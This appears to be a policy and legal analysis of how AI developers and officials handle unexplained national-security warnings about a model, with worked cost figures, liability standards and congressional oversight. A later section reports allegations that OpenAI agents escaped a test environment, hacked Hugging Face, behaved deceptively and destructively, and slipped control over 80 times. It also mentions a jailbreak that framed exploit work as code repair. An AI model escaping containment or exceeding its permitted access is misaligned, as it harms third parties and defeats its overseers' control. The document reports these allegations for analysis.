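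The third premise is the weakest. A developer can switch a hosted model back on quickly, but it may not feel free to do so while officials object. The June order lasted 18 days. Even after it was lifted, Anthropic could only promise customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services that access would return "as quickly as possible".

Suspending a model can also do users lasting harm. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, argued that the restriction on Mythos left security teams less time to find flaws with it before attackers made full use of frontier AI. If a team misses a flaw during the pause and an attacker uses it to break in, restoring the model doesn't undo the damage.

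Hospitals were among the organisations the order could harm. Ten days before it, Anthropic had extended its Glasswing programme to roughly 150 more organisations, including some in healthcare, according to a Becker's story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). It isn't clear how many of these organisations had Mythos 5 itself by June 12, since Anthropic gave that version to only a few partners.

A software failure in 2024 gives a rough idea of how suddenly losing an AI model could affect hospitals. After a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, 759 of 2,232 hospitals had detectable disruptions, according to *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. Most services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days. Hospitals depend on ordinary computers much more than on any AI model, so the outage is closer to an upper limit than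 a forecast. That difference is shrinking, though, as more physicians use AI in their practice. Their share rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, according to American Medical Association figures cited in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*. Those figures include scheduling and note-taking tools, which a clinic can more easily do without for a day.

Some withdrawals do less harm than expected. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023, using the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. For a short time, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code without the chatbot, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Programmers rely on AI far more now, so the study probably understates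 the harm a ban would do today. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only three days after release, when few customers could have come to depend on it. The same withdrawal a year after release would do more damage.

The argument therefore justifies acting quickly, but it doesn't establish that the developer should withdraw the model. It also leaves out the effect on later warnings. If an official can get a model withdrawn without giving a reason, others will try the same for weaker concerns. Developers may also protect themselves by removing abilities that defenders need. Security experts expressed this fear in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

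### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A verified official says that a model is helping attackers in a new way, but gives no details. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the warning is right, meaning that attackers are getting help they couldn't get elsewhere. If it is right, the attackers do $24 million of damage a day. Withdrawing the model would stop all of that damage but cost the developer and its users $4.8 million a day. The official promises conclusive evidence in six hours. If the warning proves right, engineers will need until the end of the tenth day to repair the model.

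If no evidence is coming and the only choice is between withdrawing the model and leaving it alone, the developer should withdraw it when the expected daily damage is greater than the daily cost of withdrawal, C. The expected damage is the probability, p, times the daily damage, H, so the developer should withdraw the model when p is greater than C/H. Here C/H is $4.8 million ÷ $24 million, or 20%. At 10%, the expected damage is $2.4 million a day, half the cost of withdrawal, so the model should stay online.

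Evidence saves almost $19 million in expected losses, because it lets the developer withdraw the model only if the warning is right. Six more hours online add an expected $0.6 million of damage (10% of $6 million), and a 10% chance of a withdrawal lasting the remaining 9.75 days adds an expected $4.7 million. The total is about $5.3 million, compared with $24 million for staying online for ten days without evidence. An official who could send evidence but doesn't wastes most of the saving.

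Suppose the developer can prevent 80% of the damage by tightening a filter, at 10% of the cost of withdrawing the model.

| Choice (all figures invented) | Expected loss over ten days |
|---|---|
| Withdraw, with no evidence coming | $48.0 million |
| Stay online, with no evidence coming | $24.0 million |
| Tighten the filter, with no evidence coming | $9.6 million |
| Withdraw for six hours, then act on the evidence | $5.9 million |
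| Stay online for six hours, then act on the evidence | $5.3 million |
| Tighten the filter for six hours, then act on the evidence | $4.9 million |

With the filter, the expected loss per day is 0.2pH + 0.1C. This is lower than the loss from doing nothing when p is above 2.5%, and lower than the loss from withdrawing the model when p is below 90%. Without a filter, the developer should withdraw the model when p is above 20%. A developer with a good partial step available should therefore act on much weaker warnings, but withdraw the model only when nearly certain.

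The filter has to target the right technique. A developer that doesn't know the technique might block a whole category of requests and still prevent only 30% of the damage, in which case withdrawal becomes the better choice at about 26%. Officials who withhold the details make a full withdrawal more likely, even if they would have been satisfied with less.

The size of the possible harm can outweigh everything else. If the damage were $1 billion a day, with a probability of 10%, the good filter would still let through an expected $20 million a day. The developer should then withdraw the model immediately and read the evidence afterwards. This part of the case for acting first is sound. But a caller shouldn't be able to settle the matter just by saying "national security", because the term could describe harm of either size. The developer should first ask what kind of harm the official expects,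 because the answer can change the decision more than any other and seldom needs to be secret.

The probability will be a guess, and a developer that earns money from the model has a motive to guess low. Someone outside sales should make the estimate, and the estimate of harm should include losses to strangers. It also helps to estimate separately whether the flaw is real and whether it gives attackers anything new. In June the bypass was real, but Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. If the promised evidence hasn't arrived after six hours, the developer should redo the calculation assuming none will come, which with these numbers would mean keeping the filter on.

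### Steps short of withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's options into five groups: restricting users, limiting how often they can use the model, restricting capabilities or features, restricting use cases, and shutdown. A developer can combine these. For example, it might block a few suspicious accounts, stop the model from running code by itself and halve the hourly request limit, while hospitals and power companies on an approved list keep full access. *Deployment corrections* recommends a low threshold for gentle responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown, which fits the thresholds in the worked example.

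OpenAI partly restricted its Astra model when it released it. The company planned a broad release but said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, so it at first reserved the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic may have had a similar option on June 12. Amazon's technique presented the work as ordinary code repair, so Anthropic might have sent all code repair requests to the less capable Opus 4.8 for a few days, if engineers could have set that up in time. Programmers would have been annoyed, but everyone else would have kept the new model. Officials had asked Anthropic to take down both models, so they might have rejected the offer, but they would have found it harder to say that Anthropic was doing nothing.

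Partial steps work only while the developer controls access, so they are of little use for a model whose weights anyone can download. Limiting access to approved customers can also fail. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, the developer rejects this option because attackers could hack those customers' accounts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the choice between partial corrections and shutdown as an unsolved technical problem. A developer can't be sure in advance how much harm a filter built in a hurry will prevent, and should test it before relying on a figure like 80%.

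### Papers to match the step

The more a step costs people who have done nothing wrong, the more an official should have to put in writing.

| Step | What the developer should get | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | A verified caller | Users keep the model, and the developer can stop at any time |
| Restriction, such as a tighter filter or a suspended function | A written summary of the concern | Engineers have to know what to restrict, and some honest users lose a service |
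| Full withdrawal | A signed statement of the legal authority, scope, deadline, factual basis and conditions for restoring access | Every user loses the model, and some can't replace it |

A developer needs little evidence to start monitoring, because even a small chance that the warning is right can justify an hour of an engineer's time. It can also search data it has already stored. Anthropic, for example, requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. The developer should do the searching itself, since a verified telephone call does not justify handing over users' conversations.

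A half-page summary from the agency is enough for a developer to impose a restriction. In it, the agency should name the model, the harm and the function that worries it, and say how confident it is and how long it wants the restriction to last. The full technical report can follow. A developer may start a restriction that causes little disruption before the summary arrives, as in the worked example, but should let it expire within a day if no summary comes.

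The signed statement for a withdrawal has five parts, and each prevents a particular dispute:

- **Legal authority.** The official names the power behind an order or writes that there is none, in which case the developer knows it may refuse.
- **Scope.** The statement lists the models, users and places affected. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5, but the government also wanted Mythos 5 withdrawn.
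- **Deadline.** It gives the time by which the developer must act, and a date on which the agency will review or end the withdrawal.
- **Factual basis.** It explains what happened and which safeguard failed, with a usable summary of anything secret.
- **Conditions for restoring access.** It describes a test that the developer can pass, and says who will judge the result.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 12 covered authority and scope, but it gave no end date and, by Anthropic's account, no details of the concern. It also set no conditions for restoring access. This omission may have mattered most, because officials gave reporters several different conditions, and Anthropic's engineers could work towards only one of them, which was a repair.

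A developer can't insist on all five parts before obeying a valid order. Anthropic complied on June 12 while publicly disagreeing. A developer in that position should send a list of the missing parts the same evening. The scale is mainly for requests and demands, which a developer may legally refuse, though it may still have to answer for the refusal later.

In Britain, complying with any request of this kind would be voluntary. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. It also warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about safety. A developer could exploit that by finding fault with one statement after another. To prevent this, the developer should have to raise all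 its questions at once, then either act on a complete answer or give written reasons for refusing.

### When the harm is imminent

The developer can act before the paperwork arrives if a verified official says that deaths or severe damage are likely within hours. The official should be able to name the harm, say roughly when it will happen, and explain why restricting this model would prevent it. That takes a minute and needn't reveal a source. The developer then takes the smallest step that would stop the harm in time, and withdraws the model only if nothing less would work.

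Anthropic's rule is slightly too narrow to cover unexplained warnings. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". That works if the developer has the inputs and can test them. An emergency rule has to allow some steps before confirmation, because a developer can't confirm the severity of an unexplained warning.

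Afterwards, the agency should complete the steps it skipped. The written confirmation should arrive within 24 hours, as for any other call, and the full signed statement within 72 hours if the model is still offline. If the statement doesn't arrive by then, the developer may restore the model, unless its own tests have found a danger. The developer should tell customers what it did and why, starting with those whose work affects people's safety. Within a few weeks, both sides should review whether the harm was real and whether the step prevented it. Without this review, officials could call every concern imminent and never find out how often they were wrong.

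### The developer's own record

The developer should keep a record that doesn't depend on the official's paperwork. Whoever takes a call writes a dated note of the time, the people on the line, the words used for any request or threat, and what the caller declined to say. Somebody then sends the official a short message restating what the developer heard. An invented example:

> At 1:04 pm you asked us to take the model offline by 2:30, saying it is a national security threat. You did not name a legal power, so we understand this as a request. Since 1:25 we have sent all code-repair requests to an older model, and we will do so until 1 pm tomorrow. We need to know what harm you expect and whether you have evidence beyond the report we hold. Please correct anything we have misunderstood.

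If there were a message like this from June 12, the public might now know when the 90 minutes began and whether anyone offered a repair. According to Barrett, the NSA in December disputed reports that it had asked laboratories to pause research. A message restating the request would be useful there too. If the official doesn't reply, the message still shows what the developer believed when it acted, though it doesn't prove that the developer heard correctly.

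The developer also keeps a list of open questions, noting when it asked each one and when it got an answer. For every step it takes or refuses to take, it records the reason, the evidence available at the time and the best argument for the other choice, since a record without that argument can easily become a one-sided defence of the decision.

Other people may read all of this. The National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) warns that regulators compare a company's public claims with internal evidence from its engineers, executives and tests, and that congressional committees can ask for internal messages and safety material. It advises companies to set up procedures for preserving documents and answering government inquiries before they need them. A note of what Anthropic's staff knew on the evening of June 12, for instance, would show whether the company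 left the exploit code out of its first statement by oversight or by choice.

### Asking for proof without stalling

In June, officials judged Anthropic's attitude by its response. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness", and a senior official complained to Fox Business of "recklessness". People close to the company reject both charges.

The officials have a point. A developer can keep serving customers while the discussion continues, so a request for proof can be a way of stalling, and officials can't easily tell whether it is. A company also invites suspicion if it argues that a flaw is trivial before it knows what the government has found. But asking for evidence isn't frivolous in itself. Officials say they consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings before they acted. If they judge seriousness by a chief executive's tone, companies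 will learn to sound alarmed. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that companies "will have to perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut".

A developer can best answer the charge by acting before it asks questions. It starts the monitoring during the call, announces a restriction if one would cause little disruption, and then says what it will do depending on the answer to each question: "If attackers are already using this, we'll withdraw the model now. If only one laboratory has the technique, we'll keep the filter on and send you test results by six." The official can see that a good answer will lead to action. Because the developer has committed itself, it also can't easily invent a new objection when the answer arrives.

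Interim measures carry some risk for the developer, because officials may treat them as an admission that the flaw is serious, or lose interest in sending evidence once they have part of what they wanted. The developer should therefore state in its message that the measure is precautionary and when it will end. It may extend the measure if the official is plainly trying to get the evidence released.

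### What to settle beforehand

Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about how hard it was to reach the company's leaders on June 12. A developer needs a duty contact who is available at every hour, as the procedure for official calls requires, and who has the authority to act. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model starts behaving dangerously overnight, and by 5 am the security team has found signs of a hack. While the chief executive is asleep, the team's leader checks the response plan and shuts the model down without further permission. A developer could let its duty contact restrict a model immediately, but require a second person's agreement to withdraw it unless the harm is imminent.

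Anthropic has said it is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Its announcement doesn't say whether officials' calls will go to that team or whether its members can restrict a model, though both would be easy to arrange.

Agreements with customers can make a pause less disruptive, which makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and safety-critical users agree on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts that guarantee minimum uptime should exempt emergencies, or a developer may feel pressed to restart a dangerous model. A hospital should try its fallback on a quiet day, since an untested plan may fail when the staff need it.

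A developer and the government can agree in advance on the scale of papers, on which of the developer's engineers may see secret evidence, and on an expert to settle technical disputes. They can also list the available restrictions, with how long each takes to apply and which users it affects. An official could then ask for a specific restriction from the list instead of demanding that the developer withdraw a whole model. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An advance agreement could provide some of that without waiting for a statute, though officials could still abandon it when a real warning comes. A joint exercise once or twice a year, with an invented warning given by telephone, would show each side whether the other intends to follow the agreement.

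## Who answers for a risk that was named but not explained

Causing harm, having to explain it and being legally liable for it are different kinds of responsibility, and they often fall on different people. Suppose an official tells a developer that its model is dangerous but gives no details, and attackers later use the model to break into a hospital. The attackers caused the damage, but the developer's failure to act and the official's failure to give details may have contributed. Congress might demand an explanation from the official, while the hospital would probably sue only the developer.

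Someone helps to cause an outcome if it would have been different without what they did or failed to do, so several people can cause the same harm. Someone has to explain an outcome if a board, a regulator or a legislature is entitled to ask them about it, even if they did nothing wrong. Someone is liable only if a particular law allows a court to punish them or order them to pay.

### Four possible outcomes

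| Case | Who helped cause the result | Who should explain it | Who might be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning right, developer acts | Officials and developer, who reduced the harm | Officials, who should show that the danger was real | The developer, if it had guaranteed customers uninterrupted service |
| Warning right, developer doesn't act | Attackers, the developer, and officials if the missing details would have allowed a repair | Developer and officials | The developer, if a court finds it careless |
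| Warning wrong, developer acts | Officials and developer, who took the model from its users | Mainly officials, and whoever gave them the tip | The developer, under its contracts; the government, rarely |
| Warning wrong, developer doesn't act | Nobody, since there is no harm | Officials for the false alarm, the developer for its reasons | Nobody, unless the developer defied an order |

A correct warning that leads to action is the best result, but outsiders can't tell it from a false alarm. In both cases, users lose a service and no attack follows. Only the officials can show that an attack was coming, so if they keep the evidence secret permanently, the developer can't prove to its customers that the interruption was worthwhile.

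If a developer does nothing about an unexplained warning that turns out to be right, most people will blame the developer. That is fair if the developer could have searched its logs or tightened a filter. It is less fair if, without the details, only withdrawing the model would have worked, because the officials who left out the details then helped cause the harm. The Democratic National Committee searched its logs after the FBI's first call in 2015 but found nothing, because the agent had given it no addresses to look for.

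The law helps injured people least when a wrong warning leads to a withdrawal. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes policy judgements and most claims based on misrepresentation, and a mistaken warning usually falls under one or both exclusions. The official also cannot be sued personally for negligence, because federal law makes the government the defendant for anything officials do within their jobs. Governments sometimes pay anyway. In November 1959 the US health secretary warned that some cranberries carried weedkiller residue. Tests cleared most of the crop, and the government later paid growers several million dollars without a court order.

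If a developer ignores a warning that turns out to be wrong, no harm follows and nobody questions the decision, even though it may have been a bad one. In the worked example, the warning had a 10% chance of being right, so a developer that sensibly left its model online would still look reckless one time in ten. Anyone judging the decision should therefore look at what the developer knew at the time and whether it took the easy steps available. Officials should be judged the same way, because they can be right to pass on a tip that turns out to be false.

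The June 2026 dispute doesn't fit into one row, because officials were right that a safeguard had failed but, judging by Anthropic's tests, wrong about the danger. Each side can defend its conduct by citing the claim that supports it.

### The source of the tip

Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models through a cloud service, and develops competing models. It loses as an investor if officials damage Anthropic but may gain as a competitor, so its motive is hard to infer from its financial interests, which also don't show whether the flaw existed.

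Andy Jassy's call to Scott Bessent probably helped cause the order, but officials might have acted without it, since The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pressing for export controls. Amazon has publicly explained little of its role.

A source in Amazon's position faces small legal risks. Lying to federal officials about something material is a crime, but an honest mistake is not. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which rests on the First Amendment right to petition the government, also protects a company from antitrust liability when it urges officials to act against a competitor, unless the petition is a sham. This protection is sensible because companies would otherwise keep quiet about flaws in rivals' models, but it means officials have to check what they are told.

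Before officials threaten anyone, they can ask the source to state its interests and have someone else reproduce the finding, which takes fairly little effort. The source should send the developer the same text that it gives officials. In June, officials described to Fox Business a far more powerful workaround than the one outside experts found in Amazon's written report. Either the officials had other evidence or the claim became exaggerated as people repeated it, and a shared text would have shown which.

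### Whether being told of a risk means knowing of it

A developer that gets an unexplained warning by phone learns that an official believes its model is dangerous. It doesn't yet know whether the official is right, and it may not even know what the danger is supposed to be. If a disaster follows, someone is bound to say that the company "knew" because an official had told it. Courts distinguish several mental states, and a vague warning helps prove some of them more than others.

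Actual knowledge means that the company was aware of the fact in question. The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn on the job, so a warning can count as known to the company even if only an employee on the night desk took the call. The fact must also be specific enough. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul argued that social media companies had aided the attack because they knew that the Islamic State used their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that general knowledge that terrorists were among the users did not amount to knowingly helping with that attack.

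A duty to inquire requires much less. In a negligence case, a court can ask what the developer should have known, and a reasonable developer that hears of a serious danger looks into it. An unexplained warning from a verified official is probably enough to trigger that duty. The developer meets it by making a reasonable effort, such as searching its logs, testing the model and asking the official for details, even if that effort fails because the official withheld them.

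Wilful blindness lies between the two. In the leading case, Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the product had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention the copying, and the lawyer found no problem. The Supreme Court held that a company is liable for encouraging others to infringe a patent only if it knows of the infringement, but that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. A company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The court rejected the lower standard of deliberate indifference to a known risk.

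Both conditions matter for AI developers. A developer that thinks a vague warning has a 10% chance of being right doesn't believe there is a high probability that the risk is real. One that asks officials for the evidence is trying to learn the fact, even if it gets none. A developer is in danger if it suspects the warning is right and then cancels a planned test, stops keeping the relevant logs, or tells its engineers not to open a report. Global-Tech is a patent case, so other laws may define wilful blindness a little differently, but courts had long used similar tests in criminal law.

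Three invented messages show how much detail each standard needs:

| What the official says | Actual knowledge of the flaw | Duty to inquire | Wilful blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your model is a national security threat." | No | Yes, though there is little to search for | Only if the developer already suspects what is wrong and avoids checking |
| "People are getting exploits out of it by calling the work code repair." | Not yet, but an hour's testing could supply it | Yes, and the developer knows where to start | Likely if it refuses to run that test |
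| The same, with inputs and outputs attached | Yes, once someone has read and reproduced them | Already met if engineers test promptly | Likely if staff leave the file unopened on purpose |

US copyright law is a useful precedent because it specifies how much detail a notice needs. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner who complains to a website must identify the work and the infringing material well enough for the site to find it. If the notice falls well short, a court can't use it as evidence that the site knew about the infringement. If it contains the essentials but lacks some formalities, the site has to contact the sender or take other reasonable steps to get a complete one. A similar rule for AI would give officials a reason to include details, since they couldn't later use a bare "national security" warning to prove that a developer knew about a risk. It would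 also stop developers from ignoring a warning that was only slightly incomplete.

Even a developer that knows of a danger doesn't automatically have to withdraw its model. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that binds no court, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive under a statute or regulation required the recall, or if the seller began a recall and handled it carelessly. A telephone request isn't such a directive. Some states go further, and a California jury can find a manufacturer negligent for not recalling a dangerous product. Courts also haven't settled when an AI model counts as a product.

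### How California pleads foreseeability

California's suit against OpenAI shows how a plaintiff can try to prove what a developer knew. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta's office began investigating after the attack and blames poor security practices. The opening of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* traces OpenAI's alleged knowledge to the company's own work, and the suit doesn't depend on a government warning.

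Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight, in an environment with weaknesses the models could exploit. He alleges that OpenAI understood this type of harm, having warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also alleges that it knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, and that it deliberately removed safeguards from them during experiments. He says OpenAI had told the public that it tested under strict control, which suggests it knew control was necessary. In the weeks before the attack, he alleges, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other companies' resources.

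The words "ignored or missed" cover both the theory that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the signs and the theory that a careful company would have noticed them. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta cites this as evidence of weak monitoring, and not knowing is a poor defence for a developer that was responsible for keeping watch.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Under unfair competition law, a misleading statement can be unlawful if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. Public nuisance can be harder to prove. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeals court required the state to prove that paint makers actually knew lead paint was hazardous in homes when they promoted it, though the state could use circumstantial evidence. Bonta's claims are allegations so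 far, and OpenAI can contest all of them.

The complaint also faults OpenAI for explaining too little. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with what the state calls a "smattering" of public material and redacted messages. Yet OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and invited outside evaluators who published their own. OpenAI may have explained that attack well and still said very little about the other incidents.

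A plaintiff could easily cite an official's unexplained warning in a negligence complaint as further evidence that the company should have been careful. Negligence usually requires that the general type of harm was foreseeable, but not that the company foresaw exactly how it would happen. A vague warning may therefore hurt a developer more in a negligence case than in one that requires actual knowledge. The developer's best reply would be to argue that "national security threat" could describe almost any harm, and to prove that it asked for more detail.

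### What to tell customers and investors

A developer that can't describe a concern can still describe its own position truthfully. It can say that it received a warning, what it has done, what it has tested, and what it doesn't know. An invented notice to customers might read:

> A US agency has told us of a security concern about this model. We do not have the technical details and have not been able to confirm it. As a precaution, we have sent code-repair requests to an older model since 1:25 pm. We will update this notice by 6 pm tomorrow.

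In its notice, the developer shouldn't say that the model is safe or that the problem is fixed, because it doesn't know what the problem is. "We have found no evidence of misuse" is true only if somebody looked, and the developer should say where they looked. Partial descriptions can also mislead. On June 12 Anthropic mentioned minor, already known vulnerabilities but not the exploit code that Fable 5 had produced in one case, and readers naturally took the description as complete.

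Officials may ask the developer to keep quiet. If the information is classified, disclosing it can be a crime, but a plain request for discretion has no legal force. The developer may reasonably agree to stay quiet when publicity would help attackers, but it can't agree to say something false. It can say "we don't comment on security matters", provided it says so every time, because otherwise people could infer from the phrase that something has happened.

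Investors have more specific rights. Under the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, they can sue a company over a half-truth but not over pure silence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024). Securities law doesn't require a company to announce every important fact as soon as it learns of it. The usual half-truth describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for reporting no material change in its risks after it had discovered a flaw that exposed Google+ users' data. Likewise, a developer that writes "governments may ask us to restrict our models" after one has already done so risks a lawsuit.

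Under the test from Basic v. Levinson (1988), whether an unexplained warning matters enough to disclose depends on how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. A 10% chance of losing a flagship model for three weeks could well matter to a company about to sell shares. Companies offering shares to the public must also describe their main risks in the offering documents, where leaving out a required fact can create liability even if the omission doesn't make another statement misleading. The rules on cybersecurity incidents offer one model for handling secrecy. A listed company normally has four business days to disclose a serious breach of its own systems, but the US attorney general can delay this by telling the Securities and Exchange Commission in writing, not just by asking the company aloud, that disclosure would endanger national security.

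### Officials without a record

Courts seldom hold officials liable for a bad warning, so accountability depends almost entirely on getting them to explain it, which requires records. A federal regulation, 36 CFR 1222.22, requires agencies to document substantive decisions and commitments that officials reach orally, including by telephone, but it doesn't entitle the developer to a copy. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was in the meeting on the morning of June 12. White House offices that only advise the president, such as hers, follow a separate law, and outsiders can't request their records until at least five years after the president leaves office.

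Judges need a decision to review, and they had one in the separate dispute over the Pentagon's supply chain label. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported in August that a judge in Northern California had found the label "unlawful retaliation". In September a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that the Pentagon had been justified in excluding Claude on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The judges disagreed sharply, but each court could examine a formal act and the reasons for it. A developer that gave in to an official's telephone call would first have to prove to the court what the official said.

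Errors about the calls spread easily without a record. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a non-profit suing over federal AI policy, says that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive. According to better evidence, Commerce set the deadline in a call more than four hours before the directive arrived. The complaint's main point about secret rules is still sound. It argues that Congress can't oversee programmes whose terms it hasn't seen, that courts can't review actions they can't identify, and that companies left out of a programme can't find out why.

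### Silence after notice of a release

Anthropic's side has said both that officials didn't object to the release of Fable 5 and that they approved it. Failing to object is much weaker than approving, and it usually has little legal effect.

Some statutes treat an agency's silence as permission. An American company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects, and the agency can still halt the trial later. Executive Order 14409 contains no such clause, and a White House official said in July that developers need no permission to release a model. If the official is right, Anthropic was free to release Fable 5 without approval, but it had no approval to rely on when officials changed their minds.

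Courts rarely hold the government to informal assurances. In Heckler v. Community Health Services (1984), a health-care provider had claimed Medicare money relying on spoken advice from the government's contractor, and the Supreme Court let the government take the money back. The justices observed that putting advice in writing makes its author think and lets others check it. A developer that wants to rely on an agency's answer should ask for it in writing and state what it will do if no written answer arrives.

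Officials still have to explain their silence. If they had weeks of notice and access to the model, they should be able to say what they tested and why their concern became urgent three days after the release. One good answer is that Amazon's researchers found the bypass only after June 9, so officials could not have consented to it by staying silent.

### The questions from Congress

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 18, while both models were still offline. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked 12 questions and requested a reply by June 26. They offered to hear secret material in a classified session, so secrecy alone would not have been a reason to refuse to answer.

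Questions 6 and 7 cover most of what is in dispute about the calls. They ask when Commerce "or any other Executive Branch component" first raised concerns with the developer, and through what channel. They also ask whether anyone requested a voluntary pause, restriction or repair before the order, how long the developer had, and whether it received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix the problem. Including other parts of the government is shrewd because some officials on the calls came from the Treasury and the White House. If asked only about its own staff, Commerce could have given an accurate answer that left them out.

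The members also asked which evaluations and red-team reports the order was based on, who had prepared them, and whether other models on the market had the same capability. They asked what would lead the department to lift the order and who would decide. They didn't ask who had brought the concern to the government or what interests that source had. Commerce might have named Amazon in an answer about outside evaluators, but only if it counted Amazon as one.

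Jeffrey Kessler answered part of the legal question when he testified to a House committee in July. His testimony didn't establish when officials first told Anthropic of the concern or what facts they gave the company, and most of the competing accounts of these points come from anonymous sources.

Five Democratic senators sent a broader letter on August 4 to Lutnick and five other senior officials, including Bessent and Wiles. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces the letter. The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked what process lets a company receive notice, submit technical evidence and appeal (item 5), and how the administration tells an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk (item 6).

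Item 7 is the most useful for spoken warnings. The senators ask what legal authority supports model changes that officials request "formally or informally", including when they mention export controls as the alternative. They also ask how the administration records those requests under federal records and freedom of information laws. A full answer would have to state whether anyone took notes on June 12 and cover the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, which no published order records.

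The senators argue that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They point out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order, but this is weak evidence because many things move share prices. Their better example is that Hugging Face, while responding to the July attack, had to use a Chinese model for the forensic work because the safeguards on American models kept blocking its requests. If developers respond to vague warnings by blocking more, defenders will have this problem more often.

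### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework under Order 14409 might have settled how officials raise a concern before a model's release, but the White House, which finished it by August 1, kept it private. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An unnamed official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

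Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models. During a 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict its own employees' use. Because officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, it would be harder to say who is responsible for a mistaken result.

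*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unresolved points, including who may see the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release in September.

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority, but not the classified tests. It sued on September 1. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which the group shared with the AI critic Gary Marcus. He used the subtitle "Very partly" for *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

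On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. The site Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list, which runs to 60 pages of documents:

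| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

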